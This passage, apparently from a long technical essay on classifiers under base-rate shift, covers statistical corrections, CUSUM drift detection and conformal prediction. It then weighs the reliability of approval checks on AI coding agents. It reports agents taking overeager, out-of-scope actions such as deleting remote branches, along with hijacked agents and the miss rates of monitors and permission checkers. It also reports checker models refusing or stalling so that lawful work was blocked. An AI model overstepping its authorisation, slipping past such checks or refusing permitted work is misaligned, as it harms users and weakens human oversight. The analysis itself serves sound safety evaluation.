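1. Start with the old base rate, π = π₀.
2. Correct the probability of every new case with the formula.
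3. Average the corrected probabilities and take the result as the new π.
4. Go back to step 2, always correcting the original probabilities, until π stops changing.

Suppose the system with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate can only flag or clear a case. At the old base rate of 10%, a flagged case has a 90.9% probability of being positive, and a cleared case has a 1.11% probability. The system now flags 1.89% of cases.

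| Round | Base rate at the start | Flagged case | Cleared case | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90.9% | 1.11% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 72.2% | 0.29% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 60.2% | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 54.3% | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Final | 1.0% | 47.6% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

With two outputs, EM gives the same 1% estimate as the alert-rate formula. It can be more accurate when the scores are graded, and it never gives a negative base rate.

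Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. When the true share of the first class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the confusion-matrix method 80.9%. Both methods were biased towards the 50% share in the training data, but EM was less biased.

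For a system that acts on flags, overestimating a low base rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. With EM's estimate of 14.7%, a case that seems 90% likely to be a target is actually about 85% likely to be one, and with the confusion matrix's 18.1%, about 82%. Still, correcting the probabilities with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true base rate would have given.

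Correcting for a new base rate when the rate hasn't changed can do slight harm, so Saerens and colleagues also describe a statistical test for whether it has changed. In all ten runs, the test detected every change they made, the smallest being from 50% to 40% or 60%, and gave no false alarms when the rate stayed at 50%.

In *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) reviewed what others had found about EM. It sometimes overshoots, and it can get stuck because an estimate that puts every case in one class reproduces itself in the next round. A direct search for the most likely base rate is also possible, since the likelihood function has no false peaks. They also stress that the classifier's probabilities must be well calibrated. EM needs this calibration much as the alert-rate formula needs an accurate F, and a new score-based method doesn't remove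 that need.

### Three tests of the corrections

Godau and colleagues' recalibration method cut expected cost by 25% in experiments on 30 medical imaging tasks, but they gave it the new class shares instead of estimating them from the classifier's outputs. They repeated every experiment with slightly altered shares to imitate imperfect estimates, and the benefits remained. Without recalibration, calibration error grew with the size of the shift. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method with one parameter, could not remove this error because it makes all predictions more or less confident without moving them towards one class. The researchers had to add a separate term for each class and reweight the calibration data to match the new shares.

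These results show that a roughly correct base rate is good enough for recalibration, at least when the rarer class isn't very rare. The rarer class's share never fell below about 9% in the two-class tasks. The later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also reports that data-driven estimates of the class shares were accurate and reliable.

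Language models that classify text without task-specific training have no training base rate to use as π₀. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that return a probability for each option on a list supplied by the user. They resampled five public text data sets so that only the class shares changed, using 50 shifts fixed in advance and later 2,000 more. For π₀, they used the model's average prediction on unshifted data.

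With this starting point, EM reduced the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It made no significant difference on the other three data sets. The improvement was small relative to the remaining error. On hate speech, EM left an average error of 25 points. Recalibrating on labelled examples before running EM reduced it to 7.

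On financial news and hate speech, starting EM from the true class shares made calibration worse than no correction, because the models' probabilities were already biased. The three decision models gave hate speech an average probability of between 44% and 58%, although it made up only 31% of the examples. So π₀ has to be the base rate that the model's outputs imply, even if that rate is wrong. Moderate shifts had little effect on accuracy here. Among the financial sentences that Jev classified confidently enough to accept, 20.5% of answers were wrong without a shift and 20.9% with one. An operator of such a model should probably fix its ordinary calibration first.

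In a third experiment, reported in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to individual patients after a correction. They applied models trained on one group of lung-cancer patients to a second group in which deaths were less common. Of the 123 patients in the second group, 28 had died within two years. The triage used conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of possible labels designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A person reviewed every patient except those whose set contained only "survives".

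Li and colleagues randomly split the second group into three parts 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the model's probabilities for the new base rate, 31 to set the triage threshold and 61 to check the results. For the model based on clinical data, the correction reduced human review from 100% of patients to 42.5%, but the system then released an average of 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so someone checking just that usual summary would have missed the problem.

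If 22.8% of patients die, a method that covers every survivor can reach 90% coverage overall while covering only 1 − 0.10/0.228, or 56%, of those who die. If the base rate were below 10%, the method could reach 90% coverage without covering any patient who dies.

Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced the releases of patients who died to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of patients to review. The samples contained too few deaths for a better result. At 90% coverage, a threshold for the rarer class needs at least nine labelled targets, and samples of 31 patients contained an average of seven. 99% coverage requires at least 99 targets, and at a base rate of 1%, an operator would have to label about 9,900 random cases to find them.

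When the system used a second model, based on scans, it released about 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the correction, so the correction wasn't always the problem. The group was small and the audit retrospective, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the example shows that an operator should check a recalibrated system on the cases it acts on, or releases, before letting it continue.

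### How many cases a shift takes to detect

An operator doesn't need a precise estimate to notice that something has changed. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which compares two explanations of the data after each case. Let f₀ be the probability of the latest output under the old base rate, and f₁ its probability under the new one that the operator wants to detect. CUSUM keeps a running total W:

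new W = max(0, old W + ln(f₁/f₀))

Before a shift, the terms added to W are negative on average, so W stays near zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the terms are positive on average after a shift, so W climbs. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches ln(A), where A is the lowest acceptable average number of cases between false alarms.

In the example, the alert rate falls from 9.9% to 1.89%. Each cleared case adds ln(0.9811/0.901), or 0.085, to W, and each alert subtracts 1.66. With A at 10,000, the alarm is triggered when W reaches 9.21. About 110 cleared cases in a row would be enough to trigger it. At the old base rate, that many cases would contain about 11 alerts.

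The average detection delay is roughly ln(A)/K. K is the average climb per case after the shift, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. If a₀ and a₁ are the old and new alert rates,

K = a₁ ln(a₁/a₀) + (1 − a₁) ln((1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀))

The table compares the example with a fall in the base rate from 0.1% to 0.01% in a system that has the same 90% sensitivity but a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The figures apply if the system acts on every alert.

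| | Fall from 10% to 1% | Fall from 0.1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alert rate before and after | 9.9%, 1.89% | 0.19%, 0.11% |
| Average cases between false alarms, A | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Divergence per case, K | 0.052 | 0.00020 |
| Cases before detection | about 180 | about 68,000 |
| Actions taken by then | 3 | 74 |
| Wrongful actions among them | 2 | 68 |

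Both base rates fall tenfold, but the second shift takes almost 400 times as many cases to detect. This is mainly because alerts are rare in the second system and more than half of them were false even before the shift, so a large fall in targets barely changes the alert rate. The stricter limit on false alarms accounts for little of the difference, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A. Raising A from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in the first example would increase the delay from about 180 cases to about 260.

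The 68 wrongful actions would have happened even without the shift. But at the old base rate, the same 68,000 cases would also have produced about 61 correct actions, whereas now they produce only six. At 1,000 cases a day, the operator would learn this after more than two months.

A rise in the base rate is the dangerous shift for a monitor that lets unflagged commands run. With the second system's error rates and A, detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would take about 56,000 cases. On average, five or six harmful commands would get through in that time, compared with about 0.5 at the old rate.

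To detect the shift much sooner than CUSUM does, the operator needs more informative data, because a cleverer rule can't do much better with the same data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit where false alarms are very rare. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM was later proved exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any fixed limit on false alarms. Lorden's criterion assumes the worst possible history before the shift, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limiting delay, ln(A)/K, for a milder criterion that averages over histories.

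These delays also assume that the operator has chosen the right new base rate to look for. If the base rate in the first example falls only to 5%, a CUSUM tuned to 1% will drift down by about 0.01 per case on average and raise an alarm only by chance. An operator can run several CUSUMs tuned to different rates, but this produces more false alarms. An alarm also shows only that the alert rate has changed, which may be due to a different case mix. Even if the base rate has changed, the first 180 cases would contain three or four alerts, far too few to measure its new value.

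### Late and selective labels

True classes, or labels, carry more information than alerts. If someone found out immediately whether each alert in the slow example was real, CUSUM could track true and false alerts separately, and the average delay would fall from 68,000 cases to about 23,000. The system would take 25 actions in that time instead of 74.

Labels usually arrive later than that. Li and colleagues had to know whether patients were alive two years after the prediction. If labels arrive 10,000 cases late, the operator learns of a shift 10,000 cases later than the formula suggests. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food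 and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them in use.

Many operators, like banks, collect labels only for the cases their systems flag. Suppose the base rate stays at 1% but sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%, perhaps because the targets have learned to avoid detection. Five times as many targets now get through. But the alert rate falls to 1.49%, so the formula gives a base rate of 0.55%. Confirmed targets also fall by almost half, which seems to confirm that estimate, and an operator would conclude that targets had become rarer.

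For some actions, even the flagged cases remain unlabelled. Nobody can inspect a parcel after it has been incinerated, and the debris of an intercepted missile may not show what it was aimed at.

Random audits of cleared cases fix this. The operator has someone check whether each audited case is a target, and counts each target found as 1/r targets, where r is that case's chance of being audited. Saerens and colleagues mention this inverse weighting as the usual solution in sample surveys when the chance of selection depends on the evidence. Among 100,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, the system with 90% sensitivity clears 100 targets. A 2% audit of cleared cases would find about two of them, and each would count as 50. If sensitivity had dropped to 50%, the audit would find about ten, and the operator would know that the targets were still there.

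The audit has to be random. If reviewers choose the cleared cases that look suspicious to them, nobody knows each case's chance of being picked, so nobody can calculate the weights. The chances can differ, as long as every case has some chance of selection. For example, the operator can audit 20% of cases just below the cut-off and 0.5% of the other cleared cases. Where the action destroys the evidence, the audit also has to include a random share of flagged cases, which someone must examine before the system acts.

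Auditing cleared cases takes a lot of work when targets are very rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a system with 90% sensitivity wrongly clears one target per 100,000 cases. A 2% audit would find one of these targets per five million cases on average, and someone would have to examine 100,000 cases to find it. Planting test cases, such as a bank's altered names, is a less laborious way to measure sensitivity.

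### Guarantees about the long run

Some methods promise to keep the error rate near a chosen level whatever happens to the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve this for conformal prediction with a simple rule. Let α be the error rate that the operator wants and α_t the level at which the method works on case t. An error means that the predicted set did not contain the true label, so err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. The method then updates its level with a step size γ:

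α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Each error lowers the level, which makes the sets larger and sends more cases to a human. Each success raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over T cases and dividing by γT gives

average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because below zero the sets contain every label and errors are impossible, while above one the sets are empty and errors are certain. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, with no assumption about the data. This guarantee concerns an average over the whole stream, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary guarantee for data that don't shift.

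This method is weak for irreversible actions because earlier successes can offset later errors. Suppose the target error rate is 1%, the step size is 0.005, and the level starts at 1%. If the first 5,800 cases are easy and the method makes no errors, the level climbs to 30%. After a sudden shift, the method could then be wrong 61 times in a row before the level fell below zero and the method deferred every case. The average error over all 5,861 cases would be 1.04%, very close to the target. A larger step size would shorten the run of errors after a given climb, but the level would also climb faster during periods without errors.

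The average also gives every case equal weight, including those on which the system does not act. When the base rate falls from 10% to 1% in the running example, the share of decisions that are wrong falls from 1.9% to 1.1%, because the system misses fewer targets, but the share of actions that are wrong rises from 9% to 52%. An adaptive method with a target overall error rate of 1.9% would raise its level because errors had fallen below the target, and would then send fewer cases to a human.

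Gibbs and Candès describe their bound as approximately tight for the worst case just after the method starts. They also gave a bound for shorter periods, but they acknowledge in their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that it relied on three assumptions that nobody can reasonably expect to hold in practice, including that the size of the shift is known. The newer method drops those assumptions and adapts its step size to the shift. Its bounds still apply to averages over a stretch of cases, so they provide little information about any one action.

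All of these updates also require a label showing whether the last prediction was right. If a label takes two years to arrive, or never arrives for cleared cases, the level stays where it was when the base rate changed. A system that acts irreversibly in the meantime needs a separate limit on what it may do.

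## How reliable approval checks on AI agents are when harmful actions are rare

For AI agents, such a limit is often an approval check. When the agent proposes to delete a file, make a payment or upload data, a classifier or a person allows or blocks the action. The dangerous shift is a rise in the base rate of the harmful actions the check is meant to catch, because allowing an action may be irreversible, while blocking it is not.

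### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a language model makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system always allows actions that only read or search. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those through version control. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier. A quick filter, tuned to block too often, checks each action, and the same model then reasons more carefully about the flagged ones. The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it.

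Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one example from the company's incident log, an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. The classifier missed 17% of the 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so the miss rate for harm that nobody noticed is unknown.

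The table applies these two rates to a million actions.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 170 |
| 0.01% | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 17 |

Anthropic's figures don't show which row applies. The small sample mostly affects the last column. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss rate between 9% and 30% would mean 90 to 300 missed actions, while the share of blocks that were correct would stay between 15% and 19%.

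A PPV of 2% can be acceptable here because a wrongful block usually leads to just one retry, though it would be unacceptable for a system that destroys parcels. In the bottom row, the check blocks about 48 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than 48 times as bad as a retry, which the loss of a production database surely is. The harmful actions that the check misses deserve more attention than the harmless ones it blocks.

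The number of actions a check blocks is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll firm Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every session consisted of 26 harmless actions.

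The base rate also affects whether the classifier's second stage is worth having. The quick filter alone misses 6.6% of overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, adding the second stage lets through 104 more harmful actions per million actions but avoids about 81,000 wrongful blocks, or roughly 780 for each extra miss. At 1%, it avoids only 77 for each extra miss. If letting through a harmful action is 300 times as bad as a wrongful block, the second stage is worth having only at the lower base rate.

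That comparison is rough, because the difference in misses comes from about five of the 52 actions. If wrongful blocks were common, they would also cause more disruption than a retry each. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and at a wrongful-block rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 after about 235 harmless actions.

### Other tasks, other error rates

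In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. This suggests that the miss rate should be much higher when requests are vague.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests to do jobs such as cleaning up files or branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch or how risky the job was. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. But among the 160 actions that the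 classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, about the same as the 31.9% of harmless actions it blocked, so a block was no evidence of harm. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are so different.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same 128 tasks, each with its own agent and permission checker. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

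The checkers missed many of these actions because they lacked information rather than because they judged poorly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, then reran the checkers on the same actions. The miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex, and all three blocked fewer authorised actions.

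| Cases given to Claude Code's checker | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that would be correct at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' own work (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier judged (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% | 0.1% |
| The same requests with the permitted scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% | about 5% |

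The bottom two rows are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs on the same actions without the extra sentence gave 10, 13 and 16 misses. The versions of auto mode also differ between studies, but the differences in results are still far too large to be noise. They reflect a case-mix shift, so Anthropic's two published rates don't apply to users who write vaguer requests than its employees do.

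Stating the scope also lowered the base rate. Of the original 384 runs, 91 ended with an out-of-scope change. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The instructions came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while users' instructions often won't be. Even so, stating limits in advance may prevent more harm than improving the checker.

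A stronger model in the checker didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checking requests to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer the second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one reviewing model let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. For the other 58, it returned no usable decision, and the software blocked the request by default. It also completed only 10 of 80 lawful requests.

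Jing and colleagues also added a second reviewer, so that both had to approve. On a test of 1,215 requests, the second reviewer caught the first's only wrongful approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests. More than a third of the requests were forbidden. If only 0.1% were, the second reviewer would, at the same rates, wrongly block about 100,000 more requests for each extra harmful action it stopped. It is far less specific than WHO's third HIV test and, unlike that test, has to check nearly every case.

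### Detectors of hijacked and misbehaving agents

Researchers have also built detectors that check the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

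One of the simple detectors trained for the study had an AUC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts, or about one in 13, would be real. That share would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", which are easy to confuse with attacks.

The trained detectors ranked cases no better than chance on a second benchmark. A published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request did much better there, with an AUC of 0.93. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would still be only about 10% with one underlying model, and with another it would be 32% on one benchmark and 5% on the other. Abbasi and colleagues ran all these detectors on finished sessions, so even a correct alert would come too late to stop an irreversible action.

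*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can give an earlier warning. Half of its 1,000 action sequences end in something unethical, and the model sees only the steps before the openly unethical one. The paper calculates precision, the share of flags that are correct, for a base rate of 8%, which is roughly the share of malicious requests among real users' queries. It acknowledges that agents may misbehave at a different rate. It sets lenient requirements of at most 25% of unethical sequences missed and at least 70% precision, but none of the seven models it reports met both. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but only 35% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%.

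If the base rate fell to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of Gemma's flags would be correct. GPT-5.4's precision was perfect, with no false positives among 500 ethical sequences, but its actual false-positive rate could still be about 0.7%. With that false-positive rate and a base rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

### Why people miss rare targets

People did better than the models on *PreAct-Bench*, though the researchers excluded the weakest annotators. The annotators also judged a sample with many unethical sequences, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

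Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people required more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.8 figure.

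The least-cost rule prescribes a higher standard of evidence when targets become rarer, so the effect isn't necessarily a mistake. A study of radiologists helps check whether having fewer false positives is worth missing more cancers. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting and missed 12% of the same cancers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, though that difference could be due to chance.

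At a prevalence of 1%, the stricter standard would miss 180 more cancers per 100,000 women and avoid about 6,900 unnecessary follow-ups. That is a good trade only if missing a cancer is less than about 39 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. It would hardly improve the PPV, which goes from 3.2% to 3.4%. (The clinic and the later session differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the later readings wouldn't affect a patient. Evans and colleagues think this should have made them less careful in the later session, not more.)

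Some of the effect is plainly wasteful, however. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory in which people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which leaves them with less evidence, whatever standard they apply to it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last response, which suggests that they had answered too fast. A short delay between approving an agent's command and executing it would give users the same chance to correct a mistake.

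Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Harmful commands come in many kinds, from leaking passwords to deleting backups, so a user may see any one kind extremely rarely even if harmful commands as a whole are less rare.

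### Attempted cures

Telling people to try harder doesn't seem to be enough, because they have surprisingly little voluntary control over how often they miss rare targets, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people how they had done. This also increased false alarms. Rewards help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

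In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets through the task instead. Volunteers searched 250 images for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the images contained one. Some volunteers also saw 50 planted images, all containing a T. These volunteers found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The planted images seem to work by making targets appear more common. In a version with two different targets, however, the benefit for each target depended on how often people had seen planted examples of it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

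Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. An organisation could similarly plant fake dangerous commands among an agent's permission prompts. It would need examples of every kind of harm it cares about, and enough of them to change what users expect, so users would have more prompts to review.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

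Users of coding agents see many prompts, and Anthropic calls the tendency to stop reading them closely "approval fatigue." By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they were careless. If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99.9%. Most of the commands that users reject would then be harmless, and users may reject them because they want the agent to do something else. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans when asked to approve them, so they do read some of what it shows them.

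A planted command is a better test of attention. In the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not depend on session length.

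Anthropic makes the product that did well in this study, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who might lose a week of work would probably check more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. It also gives no false-positive rate for either side. The decline over a session fits the low-prevalence effect, since each harmless prompt is more evidence that dangerous ones are rare, but boredom or habit would produce the same pattern. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

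Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so flagging more harmless sessions in one mode would lower that mode's percentage.

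The testers would have added little to the classifier on the planted commands. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six of those, or about 5%. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users know what they want the agent to do, an advantage this study couldn't measure because its planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester wanted. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the checkers mostly failed because they didn't know which files the user meant. The user could answer a specific question about that more reliably than a classifier could guess, though agents may not ask at the right moment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves,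 which is compatible with this study if they review a few such changes carefully instead of clicking through dozens of prompts.

### What deferral to a person achieves

Deferring to a reviewer therefore has its own error rate. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands prevents about a seventh of the harm that a perfect reviewer would. If reviewing takes the same effort, a command must be about seven times as likely to be harmful to justify sending it to this reviewer rather than a perfect one. After 50 prompts, when the reviewer catches only 5%, the command must be 20 times as likely to be harmful.

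The reviewer's error rate also depends on the share of harmful actions among the cases they see, which the operator can partly control. At a base rate of 0.1%, a person who reviews every action sees one harmful action per thousand. If they review only what auto mode blocks, about one in six is harmful, and they have fewer than 5,000 cases to check per million actions. The search experiments suggest that people would catch a larger share of the harmful actions they see when reviewing only blocked actions, though none of the experiments used permission prompts. If the base rate then falls to 0.01%, only 2% of the blocked actions are harmful, and the reviewer is likely to start missing more of them.

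Reviewing blocked actions doesn't catch the harmful ones that the classifier clears. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one in 5,900 cleared actions is harmful. This rate is well within the range where players of the baggage game found only 27% of targets.

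## When an agent should recalibrate, defer or stop

When monitoring suggests that the base rate has changed, an operator can correct the threshold, require more independent evidence, pass cases to another decision-maker, or suspend irreversible actions. However, the shift may have disrupted the conditions that each response depends on.

### Four responses to suspected drift

Correcting the threshold is the least disruptive response, because the system keeps running and nobody has to review more cases. It works if targets and non-targets still look as they did in the test, the operator has a usable estimate of the new base rate, and the test was large enough to measure error rates at the new cut-off. It fails in a case like the airport's, where alerts rose because harmless parcels had come to resemble targets.

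Another test helps if it goes wrong for different reasons than the earlier ones, the result arrives in time, and there are few enough cases to test. A third HIV test usually meets these conditions, but not for a patient whose antibodies cause false positives on all three tests. A ship's crew with a minute to decide may not have time for another test.

Deferral needs a reviewer who is better than the system on the cases in question and can answer in time. It also needs spare capacity, which a shift in base rates can use up. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike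 in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

Backlogs like this grow quickly. Suppose reviewers can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receive 50. If 500 arrive in an hour, 400 will be waiting at the end of it, and a car that sends a request then will wait four hours.

Suspending irreversible actions works if holding back is safe and the operator can keep it up until someone finds the cause. The same power cut shows how this can fail. Cars stopped where they were or pulled over, some blocking intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), and Waymo suspended its service across the city until Sunday evening. Dozens of cars stopped at busy junctions can do a lot of harm, even though one on a quiet street does little.

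A stopping rule should compare the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that does this. It withholds an output if the log-odds of harm from acting exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set amount, and withholding can trigger a safe fallback. If acting has a 2% chance of causing harm and abstaining has a 1% chance, acting about doubles the odds of harm. If both chances are near 50%, acting adds almost no risk, so stopping would do little to prevent harm. However, the paper's safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as those a predictor makes when it hasn't yet learned of a new base rate.

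An operator can also combine these responses. If holding back does little harm, it makes sense to stop first and correct the threshold only after finding the cause.

### When an agent can learn to stop asking

The agent can also learn from reviewers' answers, so that it needs to ask less and less. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when an agent can learn this way without causing a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm.

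In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs:

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

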